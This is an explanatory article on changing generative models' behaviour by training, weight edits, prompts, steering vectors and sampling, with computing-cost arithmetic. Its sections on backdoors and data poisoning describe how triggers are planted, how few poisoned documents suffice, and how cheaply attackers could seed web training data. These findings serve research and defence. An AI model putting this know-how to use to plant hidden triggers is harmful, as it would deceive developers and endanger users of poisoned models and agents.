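# Changing a generative model's behaviour with and without retraining: methods, computing costs and trade-offs

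## Where a generative model's behaviour can be changed

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Its response depends on its weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training. People can change the model's behaviour by training the weights further, using a formula to rewrite some of them, or leaving them unchanged and intervening each time the model runs.

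An image model may draw mostly men for the prompt "a photo of a CEO". The prompt doesn't specify a gender, so the result depends on the model's training. A systematic skew of this kind is called an output bias. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image models whose weights anyone can download. Face-analysis software labelled 76.4% of the images as men. The newest generation was the least skewed, at 70.1%, but the one before it was the most skewed, at 81.0%. The direction of the skew can also differ between models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared a Google model with an OpenAI model on prompts such as "a human being" and found that Google's drew mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men.

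The measured size of a bias depends on what the model's output is compared with. Gupta and Brown measured the distance both from an even split and from the actual American workforce, in which women hold 31% of chief executive jobs. A model that drew women in 31 of 100 CEO pictures would match the workforce but be 19 percentage points short of an even split. Anyone correcting this bias therefore has to choose a target first, which is not a technical decision.

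### From a prompt to an image

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. The parts of such a model are easy to see in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model that bias researchers still use.

A tokeniser first splits "a photo of a CEO" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number. A neural network called a text encoder then turns those IDs into an embedding, the numbers that represent the text in all later steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the embedding is a grid of 77 by 768 numbers, according to *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025).

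The denoiser then takes a grid of random numbers, estimates how much of it is noise given the embedding, subtracts some of that noise and repeats. Gupta and Brown ran 30 of these steps per image. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the picture follows the text. Finally, a decoder expands the cleaned-up grid, a compressed form of the image, into pixels. A different random start gives a different picture of a CEO, so a bias only becomes visible across many images.

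Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, compress the whole path into one line:

image = γ(λ(x, φ_L), φ_G)

Here x is the tokenised prompt, λ is the text encoder with weights φ_L, and γ is the image-producing part with weights φ_G. Changing x, either set of weights, or the embedding that λ passes to γ can change the model's behaviour.

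Newer models keep this layout with stronger parts. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early models mostly used text encoders in the style of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, while many recent ones use a full language model. The model described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) still has an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder, but its encoder is a language model that also handles images.

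### From a prompt to a text

A language model also begins by cutting the prompt into tokens and looking up an embedding for each. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. The values computed along the way, for one particular input, are activations. (Image models have them too, inside the text encoder and the denoiser.) The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula converts the scores z into probabilities:

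p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually adjust. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the process repeats for the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The CEO picked up" and, for simplicity, only "his" and "her" can follow, with scores of 2 and 1. The chance of "his" is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. A sampler that always picks the top-scoring token will pick "his" every time. The weights are the same in all three cases, so changing the sampling setting can turn a mild preference in the weights into a total one in the output without retraining.

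### Changing the weights

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers feed the model huge numbers of captioned images or pages of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights to reduce its error.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares an image model trained on the company's full dataset with one trained on a version without violent and sexual pictures. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first model produced more men than women, and the second produced almost exclusively men. The filters had removed 14% of captions containing "woman" but only 6% of those containing "man". OpenAI then gave extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out, which moved the model's behaviour back towards that of the model trained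 on the full data. This reweighting was meant to correct only the bias that filtering had added, so it did not target the original skew towards men.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. After pretraining, the Qwen-Image-2.0 developers trained their model on carefully selected images, then ran another round of training in which reward models scored its outputs for qualities such as aesthetics and fit to the prompt. For the CEO problem, a developer might fine-tune on a balanced set of portraits, or reward the model when about half of the portraits in a batch show women.

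Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen grid of weights W and adds the product of two thin grids, so that the model computes with

W + s·BA

where s is the strength. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 50, B is 768 by 50 and A is 50 by 768, which makes 76,800 numbers to train. Together the two grids form the adapter, a small add-on that its owner can remove again. *LightFair* (2025) trained an adapter of exactly this rank on the text encoder of an image model in order to reduce social bias. LoRA is cheaper than full fine-tuning, but it is still training: as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, point out, it depends on gradients like any other fine-tuning.

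A training-free weight edit also changes the weights permanently, but it calculates the new values with a formula instead of gradient descent. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) applied one to nearly the same CEO example. The edit made the model treat a source phrase, "A CEO", more like a destination phrase, "A female CEO". Too strong an edit would replace one skew with the opposite one, so the researchers searched for a separate strength for each of 35 professions, aiming for half women and half men.

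### Changing what happens during a run

Inference means running a trained model. Inference-time control changes the prompt, the internal values or the sampling while the model produces an output, and leaves the weights as they are. The term "retraining-free" covers both inference-time control and training-free weight edits, since neither uses gradient training. An edit stays in the weights file, whereas an inference-time change ends when someone stops applying it.

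The simplest inference-time change is to the prompt. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five image models for pictures of a CEO, first with a neutral prompt and then with explicit instructions about diversity. The share of women rose from 0% to 100% in Grok-2 and from 0% to 60% in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, but fell from 56% to 33% in FLUX.1-dev. With ten images per condition, the exact percentages are unreliable, though the change in Grok-2 is hard to attribute to chance. Developers can also intervene. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that the company applied "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender.

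One step further along the path is the embedding. Vice and colleagues averaged the embeddings of many prompts about one group, did the same for another group, and used the averages as landmarks. The difference between two such averages is a steering vector, a direction that pushes outputs towards or away from a trait. In the basic form of the method, the new embedding is

X′ = X + S·(c_women − c_men)

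where X is the embedding of the CEO prompt, the two c terms are the averages, and S is the strength. Raising S should produce more women. It doesn't follow that every operation on embeddings behaves so well: *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) tested a method that removes biased directions from the embedding, and for some combinations of model and prompt the gender bias got worse.

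Activation steering applies the same idea deeper inside the model. In the usual method for language models, described by Ostermann and colleagues, a researcher picks a concept, computes its direction from the activations, and adds that direction at chosen layers while the model generates text. If a language model's fictional CEOs are all men, the researcher might compute the direction by contrasting activations from stories about women with those from stories about men. In image models, researchers can similarly intervene during the denoising steps, as *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) does.

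Sampling is the last stage where an operator can change a model's behaviour. The operator can raise a language model's score for "her" just before it samples the next word, or generate a large batch of images and keep a balanced selection. Gupta and Brown warn that changing the guidance scale, an ordinary quality setting, can also shift the demographics of the output substantially.

Developers of large models work at several of these places at once. The Qwen-Image-2.0 team built a system that sorts the model's failures by cause. If the model lacks knowledge, the system finds more pretraining data. If the reinforcement learning fell short, the system adjusts the rewards. If the model could have drawn the picture but misinterpreted the request, the system improves the software that rewrites users' prompts.

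### What access each change requires

Much of this is out of reach for an ordinary user because many of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the provider's interface. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. The paper is about outside evaluators, but the levels also apply to anyone who wants to alter a model. Black-box access means sending prompts and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or activations, and can include fine-tuning on one's own data. White-box access is unrestricted and includes the ability to change activations.

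| Place | Least access that normally suffices | Retraining-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The developer's dataset and the means to train on it | No |
| Weights, by fine-tuning or LoRA | The weights file, or a fine-tuning service run by the provider | No |
| Weights, by formula | The weights file | Yes |
| Prompt | A public interface | Yes |
| Embedding | Control of what passes from the text encoder to the denoiser | Yes |
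| Activations | The ability to write internal values as well as read them | Yes |
| Sampling | Whatever settings the provider exposes; all of them on one's own copy | Yes |

Changing a model without retraining it can require more access than fine-tuning does. A customer can fine-tune some closed models through a provider's service without holding the weights, but adding a steering vector to the same model's activations would take white-box access. Vice and colleagues present their embedding method as needing no access to the weights. That is strictly true, but the method does need control over the text encoder's output, which a public image service does not normally provide. Language-model services are sometimes a little more open. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some return the scores or probabilities of the top few candidate tokens, perhaps only five.

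Pretraining data is the hardest item in the table to access. Zeng and colleagues observe that many leading image models have public weights but no public account of their training data. Someone who downloads such a model can change everything in the table except its pretraining data.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored image model might produce normal pictures for most prompts but add a company's logo whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase.

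Vice and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as "extreme bias manipulations". The comparison is sound because output biases and backdoors both shift how often a model produces something. If a model draws men for 90% of CEO prompts against a target of 50%, the bias is 40 percentage points and applies every time. A backdoor pushes the frequency of its target towards 100% when the trigger is present and leaves it roughly unchanged otherwise. A technique that can move the CEO pictures towards balance can therefore, in principle, also move them towards a different target when a trigger is present.

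"Conditional" matters more to the definition than "extreme". Gupta and Brown found that between 97% and 100% of the programmers in their images were men in every generation of the model they tested, without any trigger. A bias that strong is visible in the first few dozen images. But an inspector could generate thousands of images of CEOs from a backdoored model and find nothing unusual, because none of the prompts contained the trigger.

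## Why bias and backdoor methods have mostly changed the weights

Vice and colleagues offered their embedding method as an alternative to training. In 2024 they wrote that the leading methods for shifting a model's biases or planting backdoors in it generally relied on training or fine-tuning. They objected that training takes a lot of computing and fixes the strength of the change, so anyone who wants a slightly weaker or stronger version has to train again.

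Both objections have some merit. But training has advantages that are hard to get in any other way, so researchers weren't being wasteful when they chose it.

### What training offers

To fine-tune a model, a developer needs only examples of the desired behaviour or some way of scoring it, and doesn't have to know which weights are responsible or how the model represents the concept. To use a steering vector, someone has to find a direction in the embeddings or activations that corresponds to the trait, and such a direction has to exist. There is probably one for generating more women as CEOs, but there may not be one for answering tax questions the way a firm's accountants would. A developer could instead fine-tune the model on a collection of sample answers.

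Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data, illustrates the range of behaviours that training can create. In the studies described later in this section, language models learned to produce gibberish, switch from English to German, comply with harmful requests, favour one car maker over another and run a harmful command on a user's computer. In each case gradient descent produced the behaviour, and the researchers mainly had to change the set of examples.

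Training doesn't always succeed, though. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on doctored pictures so that an image classifier trained on its output would inherit a backdoor. With ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor in the classifier worked only 2.5% of the time. The researchers had to change both the pictures and the training procedure to raise that to 46.5%. They attribute the difficulty to the pretrained model's strong existing tendencies, which make new, fine-grained patterns hard to learn.

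A backdoor also needs a place to store the rule that links its trigger to the hidden behaviour, either in the weights or in the software around the model. Vice and colleagues' retraining-free backdoor stores it in the software, which checks each prompt for a trigger and shifts the embedding when it finds one. Anyone who reads that code can see the check. A rule in the weights is much harder to find because it is spread across small differences in a huge number of values.

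Such a rule can also be very selective. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models on poisoned data and turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average score on standard ability tests was within one point of the clean models' average.

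Bias correction can also depend on the prompt. A developer may want to balance the pictures for "a CEO" without altering those for "Abraham Lincoln". One way to do this is to fine-tune the model on examples of both.

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't control how other people run it. They load the weights into their own software, which includes any changes the attacker made to the weights but not a steering vector or hidden instruction the attacker was applying separately. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to attackers running their own code through a victim's coding agent. The backdoor that Lu and colleagues studied can reach even a victim who never deploys the image model. The victim only uses the model's pictures to train a classifier, and the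 backdoor ends up in the classifier's weights.

Building a correction into the weights also helps honest developers who release their models' weights, because they can't make everyone who downloads them apply a steering vector.

Finally, a trained change need not add computation to each output, whereas a longer prompt or an extra guidance calculation adds some every time. A fully fine-tuned model has as many weights as before and does the same amount of work per image. A LoRA adapter adds no work either if its owner calculates W + s·BA once and saves it in place of W.

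Adding a steering vector to the text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 59,136 additions per prompt, one for each number in the 77-by-768 grid, which is negligible next to the computation needed for denoising. Avoiding extra computation at each use is therefore a reason to prefer training to more computationally demanding kinds of inference-time control, but hardly a reason to prefer it to Vice and colleagues' method.

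### Bias correction without training the image model

The claim was overstated as a description of work on bias. Vice and colleagues cite ten references for it, but several don't match it.

One is a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues on the embeddings of individual words. They found a direction in the embeddings that corresponded to gender, then removed it from words that should be neutral, such as job names. This is vector arithmetic, as Vice and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper, and it closely resembles their own technique. It didn't involve an image generator, so it doesn't prove that the approach would work on one. Another of the ten, StableBias, measures bias and doesn't change the model. A third, PreciseDebias, does involve fine-tuning, but of a language model that works on the prompts.

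The same paper's survey of related work includes more exceptions. SEGA, short for semantic guidance, uses vector arithmetic to shift the denoising process while the image model runs. ITI-GEN learns a better prompt from reference images, which is a form of training, but it leaves the image model's weights unchanged. The formula-based edit that made "A CEO" behave more like "A female CEO" dates from 2023. So by the time Vice and colleagues were writing, developers already had several options for correcting an image model's bias without training the model.

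The objection about strength is also weaker than it looks, because LoRA lets the user change the strength after training without computing gradients. In W + s·BA, setting the strength s to 0 restores the original model, 1 applies the full trained change, and 0.5 applies half of it. If a developer has trained an adapter that makes half of the generated CEOs women, and then decides to match the 31% in the American workforce, lowering s might be enough.

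Full fine-tuning has no such built-in dial, but anyone with both the old and new weights can try something similar by using weights partway between them.

Rescaling can't guarantee a particular output. Halving the strength may not halve the shift in the share of women, because a neural network's output doesn't change in strict proportion to changes in its weights. The user has to generate a batch of images at each of several strengths and count the results. Steering vectors have the same drawback. Vice and colleagues chose their strengths by generating images at many settings and counting the results with a classifier.

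### What a trained backdoor costs

The claim that methods have mostly changed the weights is better supported for backdoors than for bias. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) agree in *REDEditing* that existing attacks on image models mainly relied on fine-tuning, and they describe two well-known attacks as slow and needing large amounts of data.

An attacker who trains a backdoor generally adds poisoned examples to the training data, alters the training objective (the quantity that gradient descent is used to reduce), or does both. The attack may change the text encoder, the denoiser or both. The success rates that Vice and colleagues collected from earlier papers range from 47% to nearly 100%, but those papers used different targets and measures, so the rates cannot be used to rank the attacks.

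Lu and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons of computing time. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten classes of image took 1 GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for one hour), while training a diffusion model from scratch on 200 classes took 393 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning therefore took 0.1 GPU-hours per class, about a twentieth of the almost 2 GPU-hours per class that training from scratch took.

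The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is coarse. They fine-tuned on a single RTX A6000 and trained from scratch on four H100s, which are much faster, so the gap in computation was probably wider than the gap in GPU-hours. Counting GPU-hours per class is also odd, because an attacker has to complete the whole run, which took 1 GPU-hour for fine-tuning and 393 for training from scratch. The figure for fine-tuning excludes the pretraining of Stable Diffusion, which someone else had already done, and this is largely why fine-tuning takes so little computing.

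Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch and implanted backdoors almost as effectively. When Lu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger, the backdoors worked 64% and 47% of the time with fine-tuning, compared with 67% and 52% with training from scratch.

The cost of training a backdoor into a model depends on where the attacker starts. Most people can't afford to train a large model from scratch, but they can afford to fine-tune an existing one. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), an article from Taiwan, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Editing the weights directly can cut the cost further. In 2025, a year after Vice and colleagues' paper, Guo and colleagues used this method to plant backdoors in image models without any training.

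### When the victim pays for the training

In all of these cases the attacker trains, or at least edits, the model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead places harmful examples where a developer is likely to collect them, without training or editing the model. The developer then pays for the training run that inserts the backdoor.

An attacker may pay only a small part of the total cost of a backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That would be about 40,000 images. The estimate covers only the cost of getting control of the data, and doesn't establish whether those images would produce a working backdoor.

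In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models relatively safe because developers train them on more of it. The team pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to try to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

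A hundred documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They regarded a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the perplexity of the triggered outputs rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was much the same. One plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the documents' smaller share.

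Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same when they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune one of its closed models.

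The figure of 250 may not hold for every model or behaviour. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and 13 billion weights is small for a current model. Anthropic says in its own summary of the study that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

*Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean data made a planted habit stronger, so developers can't rely on clean data to dilute poisoned examples. The habit was a harmless one, answering in German under a certain condition. Even 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced the German answers at most 4% of the time in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, but far fewer were enough when mixed with clean data. The number of poisoned examples still mattered a great deal. With 100,000 clean examples, the effect disappeared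 when the number of poisoned ones fell from 500 to 400, though the minimum needed appeared to depend on how the training was set up.

Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. But they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Two studies from 2026 went further and found opposite trends with model size.

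In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor survived a full course of clean post-training, and larger models retained it better. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. The success rate rose from 13% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. This measure favours the attacker, since a chance of about 8% per try would produce the 93% if every prompt carried the same risk. With a different kind of trigger, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%.

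Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than the 2025 study, about 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion) compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They tried much smaller amounts as well, and the largest model still occasionally issued the command with about 500,000 tokens of poison.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. Pretraining on the poisoned data shifted the models' preferences by about 19 percentage points at almost every model size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model (65 million weights) kept about 40% of the shift, while the largest (1.3 billion) kept less than 15%.

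These findings may be compatible. A preference between car makers affects ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning has a chance to change it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive through clean fine-tuning because the trigger never comes up. This explanation is a guess, and the two experiments differ in other ways. For example, Hu and colleagues designed their poison to survive later training.

An attacker's hardest task may be getting poisoned documents into the training data. Anthropic notes that knowing 250 documents are enough doesn't help an attacker who can't get that many into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to add text, such as a comment, to a random public web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final dataset. Many pages don't accept comments, and the software that prepares training data discards most of the pages that do. At that rate, an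 attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage. Their estimate comes from one public data-preparation system, and a company with stricter filters would be harder to reach.

If the poison does get through, the developer may have to pay for training twice, while the attacker pays for neither run. Graf and colleagues note that repairing a model poisoned during pretraining may mean retraining it from scratch. Their own 1.3-billion-weight model took about nine hours to train on four multi-processor servers, and commercial models are far larger.

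## Counting what a change costs

GPU-hours and dollar figures like those in the last section measure only part of what a change requires. Someone who fine-tunes a model also needs enough memory to hold it during training, examples to train on, several attempts to find good settings, and a way to check that the change worked. The table separates one-time requirements from those that recur with every output.

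| Cost | One-off | Per-use |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The training run, or calculating an edit or a steering vector | Longer prompts, unmerged adapters, extra samples |
| Memory | Weights, gradients and other values needed in training | Weights, plus any cached prompts or adapters |
| Storage | Saved copies from trial runs | None per output, but every version takes up space for as long as someone keeps it |
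| Data and labels | Training examples, or contrasting prompts for a vector | Usually none |
| Search over settings | Repeated runs, or repeated batches of outputs | None, unless the strength varies by prompt |
| Testing | Generating and labelling outputs before release | Spot checks, and a new round whenever the model changes |

The calculations below use a language model with 8 billion weights. It has the same shape as the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with downloadable weights. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that it represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

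### Computation in training

Researchers count computing work in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the result to a running total. Because of these two operations, one forward pass (running the model from input to output) takes about 2 FLOPs per weight per token.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the model's error would change if each value inside it changed slightly. At every layer it computes gradients for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs, and gradients for the layer's weights. Each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use the same rule:

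training FLOPs ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The rule leaves out the computation for attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. In the 8-billion-weight model, it would equal the rest of the computation only at around 50,000 tokens, so leaving it out makes little difference for ordinary fine-tuning examples, which are much shorter.

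Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, perhaps 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Full fine-tuning takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, it got about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second out of each H100 GPU, 41% of the chip's theoretical maximum. At that rate, the fine-tuning run would take 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes of GPU time. A small team would probably run less efficiently than Meta, but even at a quarter of the speed the run would take 80 minutes.

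LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much computation. The argument comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company. Take a square grid of weights W with d rows and d columns. For every token, full fine-tuning does three calculations with it, where a bar marks a gradient:

- y = Wx, the forward pass
- x̄ = Wᵀȳ, the gradient for the inputs
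- W̄ = ȳxᵀ, the gradient for the weights

Each takes d² steps of one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 3d². LoRA still has to do the forward pass. It also has to compute x̄, even though W is frozen, because the adapters in lower layers can learn only from a gradient that has passed through W. But it can skip W̄, since nothing is going to update W. In its place LoRA does all three calculations for the thin grids A and B, which contain d × r numbers each at rank r. That adds 6dr steps, so

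LoRA ÷ full fine-tuning = (2d² + 6dr) ÷ 3d² = 2/3 + 2r/d

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the ratio is 0.674. The example run therefore takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs with LoRA, or 13 minutes instead of 20.

That saving in computation may not make training faster, though. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAFusion*, timed a single layer with an adapter attached and found that multiplying by the frozen weights took only about 60% of the time. The adapter took the rest, mostly because the GPU kept moving large grids of activations in and out of memory to do very little arithmetic with them. If the two remaining calculations with W take one unit of time each, the LoRA layer takes about 3.4 units, compared with 3 for full fine-tuning, so the theoretical saving disappears. Their software recovers part of it. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, found a similar slowdown on small models.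 With texts of 1,024 tokens, the forward and backward passes of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT2-xl took 28% longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

### Memory

The 20-minute run doesn't fit in the memory of one H100. Meta's H100s had 80 GB each. Holding the model's weights for ordinary use takes 2 bytes per weight, or 16 GB, but a standard training setup needs 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) explains what takes up memory during training. Adam, one of the most popular forms of gradient descent, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight. In mixed-precision training, the GPU does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers for speed but stores the values needed for updates as 32-bit numbers, partly because rounding to 16 bits could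 erase a very small update.

| Value stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

For 8 billion weights that makes 128 GB. By the same arithmetic, Zhu and colleagues put a 70-billion-weight model at 1,120 GB.

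The 16-byte figure is a convention, and developers can use less memory. *M+Adam* (2026) lists setups that need 8 to 10 bytes per weight, including gradients, because they store the averages or the copy of the weights less precisely. At 8 bytes per weight, the example model would take 64 GB and might just fit on an H100.

LoRA needs much less memory because only the adapter needs gradients and running averages. A rank-16 adapter on every weight matrix in the model's layers has about 42 million weights. At 16 bytes each, they add 0.7 GB to the 16 GB of frozen weights. This reduces the memory for weights, gradients and averages almost eightfold, but the arithmetic by a third at most. For the 70-billion-weight model, Zhu and colleagues give 142 GB instead of 1,120 GB.

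Both methods also have to store activations, the values from the forward pass that the backward pass uses, and these can take up more memory than the weights. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that a 1.5-billion-weight model needs about 60 GB for activations when it processes 32 texts of roughly a thousand tokens at once. Developers can reduce this by processing fewer texts at a time. They can also discard most of the activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, which reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds roughly one forward pass. Full fine-tuning then takes 8 FLOPs per weight per token instead of 6, and LoRA takes about 6 instead of 4, so LoRA needs three quarters as much computation as full fine-tuning instead of two thirds.

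### Data, settings and repeated runs

The example assumed that 10 million tokens of training data already existed. If people had to write the 20,000 examples at ten minutes each, they would need more than 3,300 hours, compared with 20 minutes of GPU time. A developer could instead ask a stronger model to write them. At the November 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, 10 million tokens of output cost $100 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $400 from Claude Fable 5.2. Someone would still have to check the examples and discard the bad ones.

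Training on rewards requires fewer written examples but adds the computation needed to generate answers for scoring. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 maths problems and sampled 32 answers to each. If the 8-billion-weight model wrote 320,000 answers of 300 tokens each, generating them alone would take 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about three times the total for the full fine-tuning run above. Answers to maths problems are often longer than this, which would take more computation.

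Developers also usually need more than one training run, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, strongly affects the result and nobody can calculate its best value exactly in advance. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of learning rates for every condition it tested and found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer who switches from one method to the other without changing the rate may wrongly conclude that the new method doesn't work.

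Chance also affects the results, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning that repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds. On larger tasks, the two methods differed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, a difference that a single run of each could easily have missed or reversed. Trying five learning rates with ten seeds each would mean repeating the 20-minute run 50 times, which takes nearly 17 GPU-hours. A developer who only wants a model that works can manage with fewer runs.

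Storing fifty fully fine-tuned models takes 800 GB at 16 GB each, not counting the extra values needed to resume training. Fifty rank-16 adapters take about 4 GB.

### Costs that return with every output

For a change made at inference time, the useful baseline is the compute a request would use without it. If a user's question is 100 tokens long and the answer is 300, the model processes 400 tokens at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs each, for a total of 6.4 × 10¹² FLOPs.

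*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) compares several ways of controlling a language model on this basis. Wu argues that researchers too often say steering vectors need little computation without working out how much the alternatives need, and that an instruction in the prompt adds almost none when the conversation is long. The challenge is fair, but his numbers need redoing. His formula leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold about four fifths of the weights in each layer of the example model. It also leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt. It seems to include only one attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) with 64 numbers, whereas the example model has 32 heads with 128 numbers each.

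The overhead figures also conflict. For a 400-token prompt in a 16,384-token conversation, the article's text implies 0.001%, the table gives 0.06%, and the formula gives 0.11%.

*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, gives formulas that include all the heads. For each earlier token, a head does one calculation to measure its relevance and another to use its content. Across all 32 heads and 32 layers of the example model, these calculations total about 524,000 FLOPs per earlier token. A 200-token instruction therefore adds about 10⁸ FLOPs, or 0.7%, to every later token. In Wu's example of 400 tokens in a long conversation, the overhead is just under 1%. That is far more than he reports, but small enough to support his conclusion about this part of the computation.

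To read the instruction, the model has to process 200 more tokens, which takes 3.2 × 10¹² FLOPs and increases the computation for the example request by half. Leaving out this step matters much more than the formula's other problems.

Caching removes most of that cost. The software keeps the intermediate values that attention needs, about 26 MB for 200 tokens, and reuses them for the next request that begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes and at most a tenth of the normal price to reuse it, and each reuse restarts the five minutes. But OpenAI doesn't cache anything shorter than 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, so a 200-token instruction can benefit there only as part of a longer opening that stays the same across requests.

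The uncached instruction may raise a customer's bill by less than the FLOP count suggests, because providers charge more for output than for input. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and adding the instruction in the example raises the price of the request by 12.5%. Caching short prompts doesn't save much time either. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching cut the time to the first token of the answer by 7% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67% for prompts of more than 150,000.

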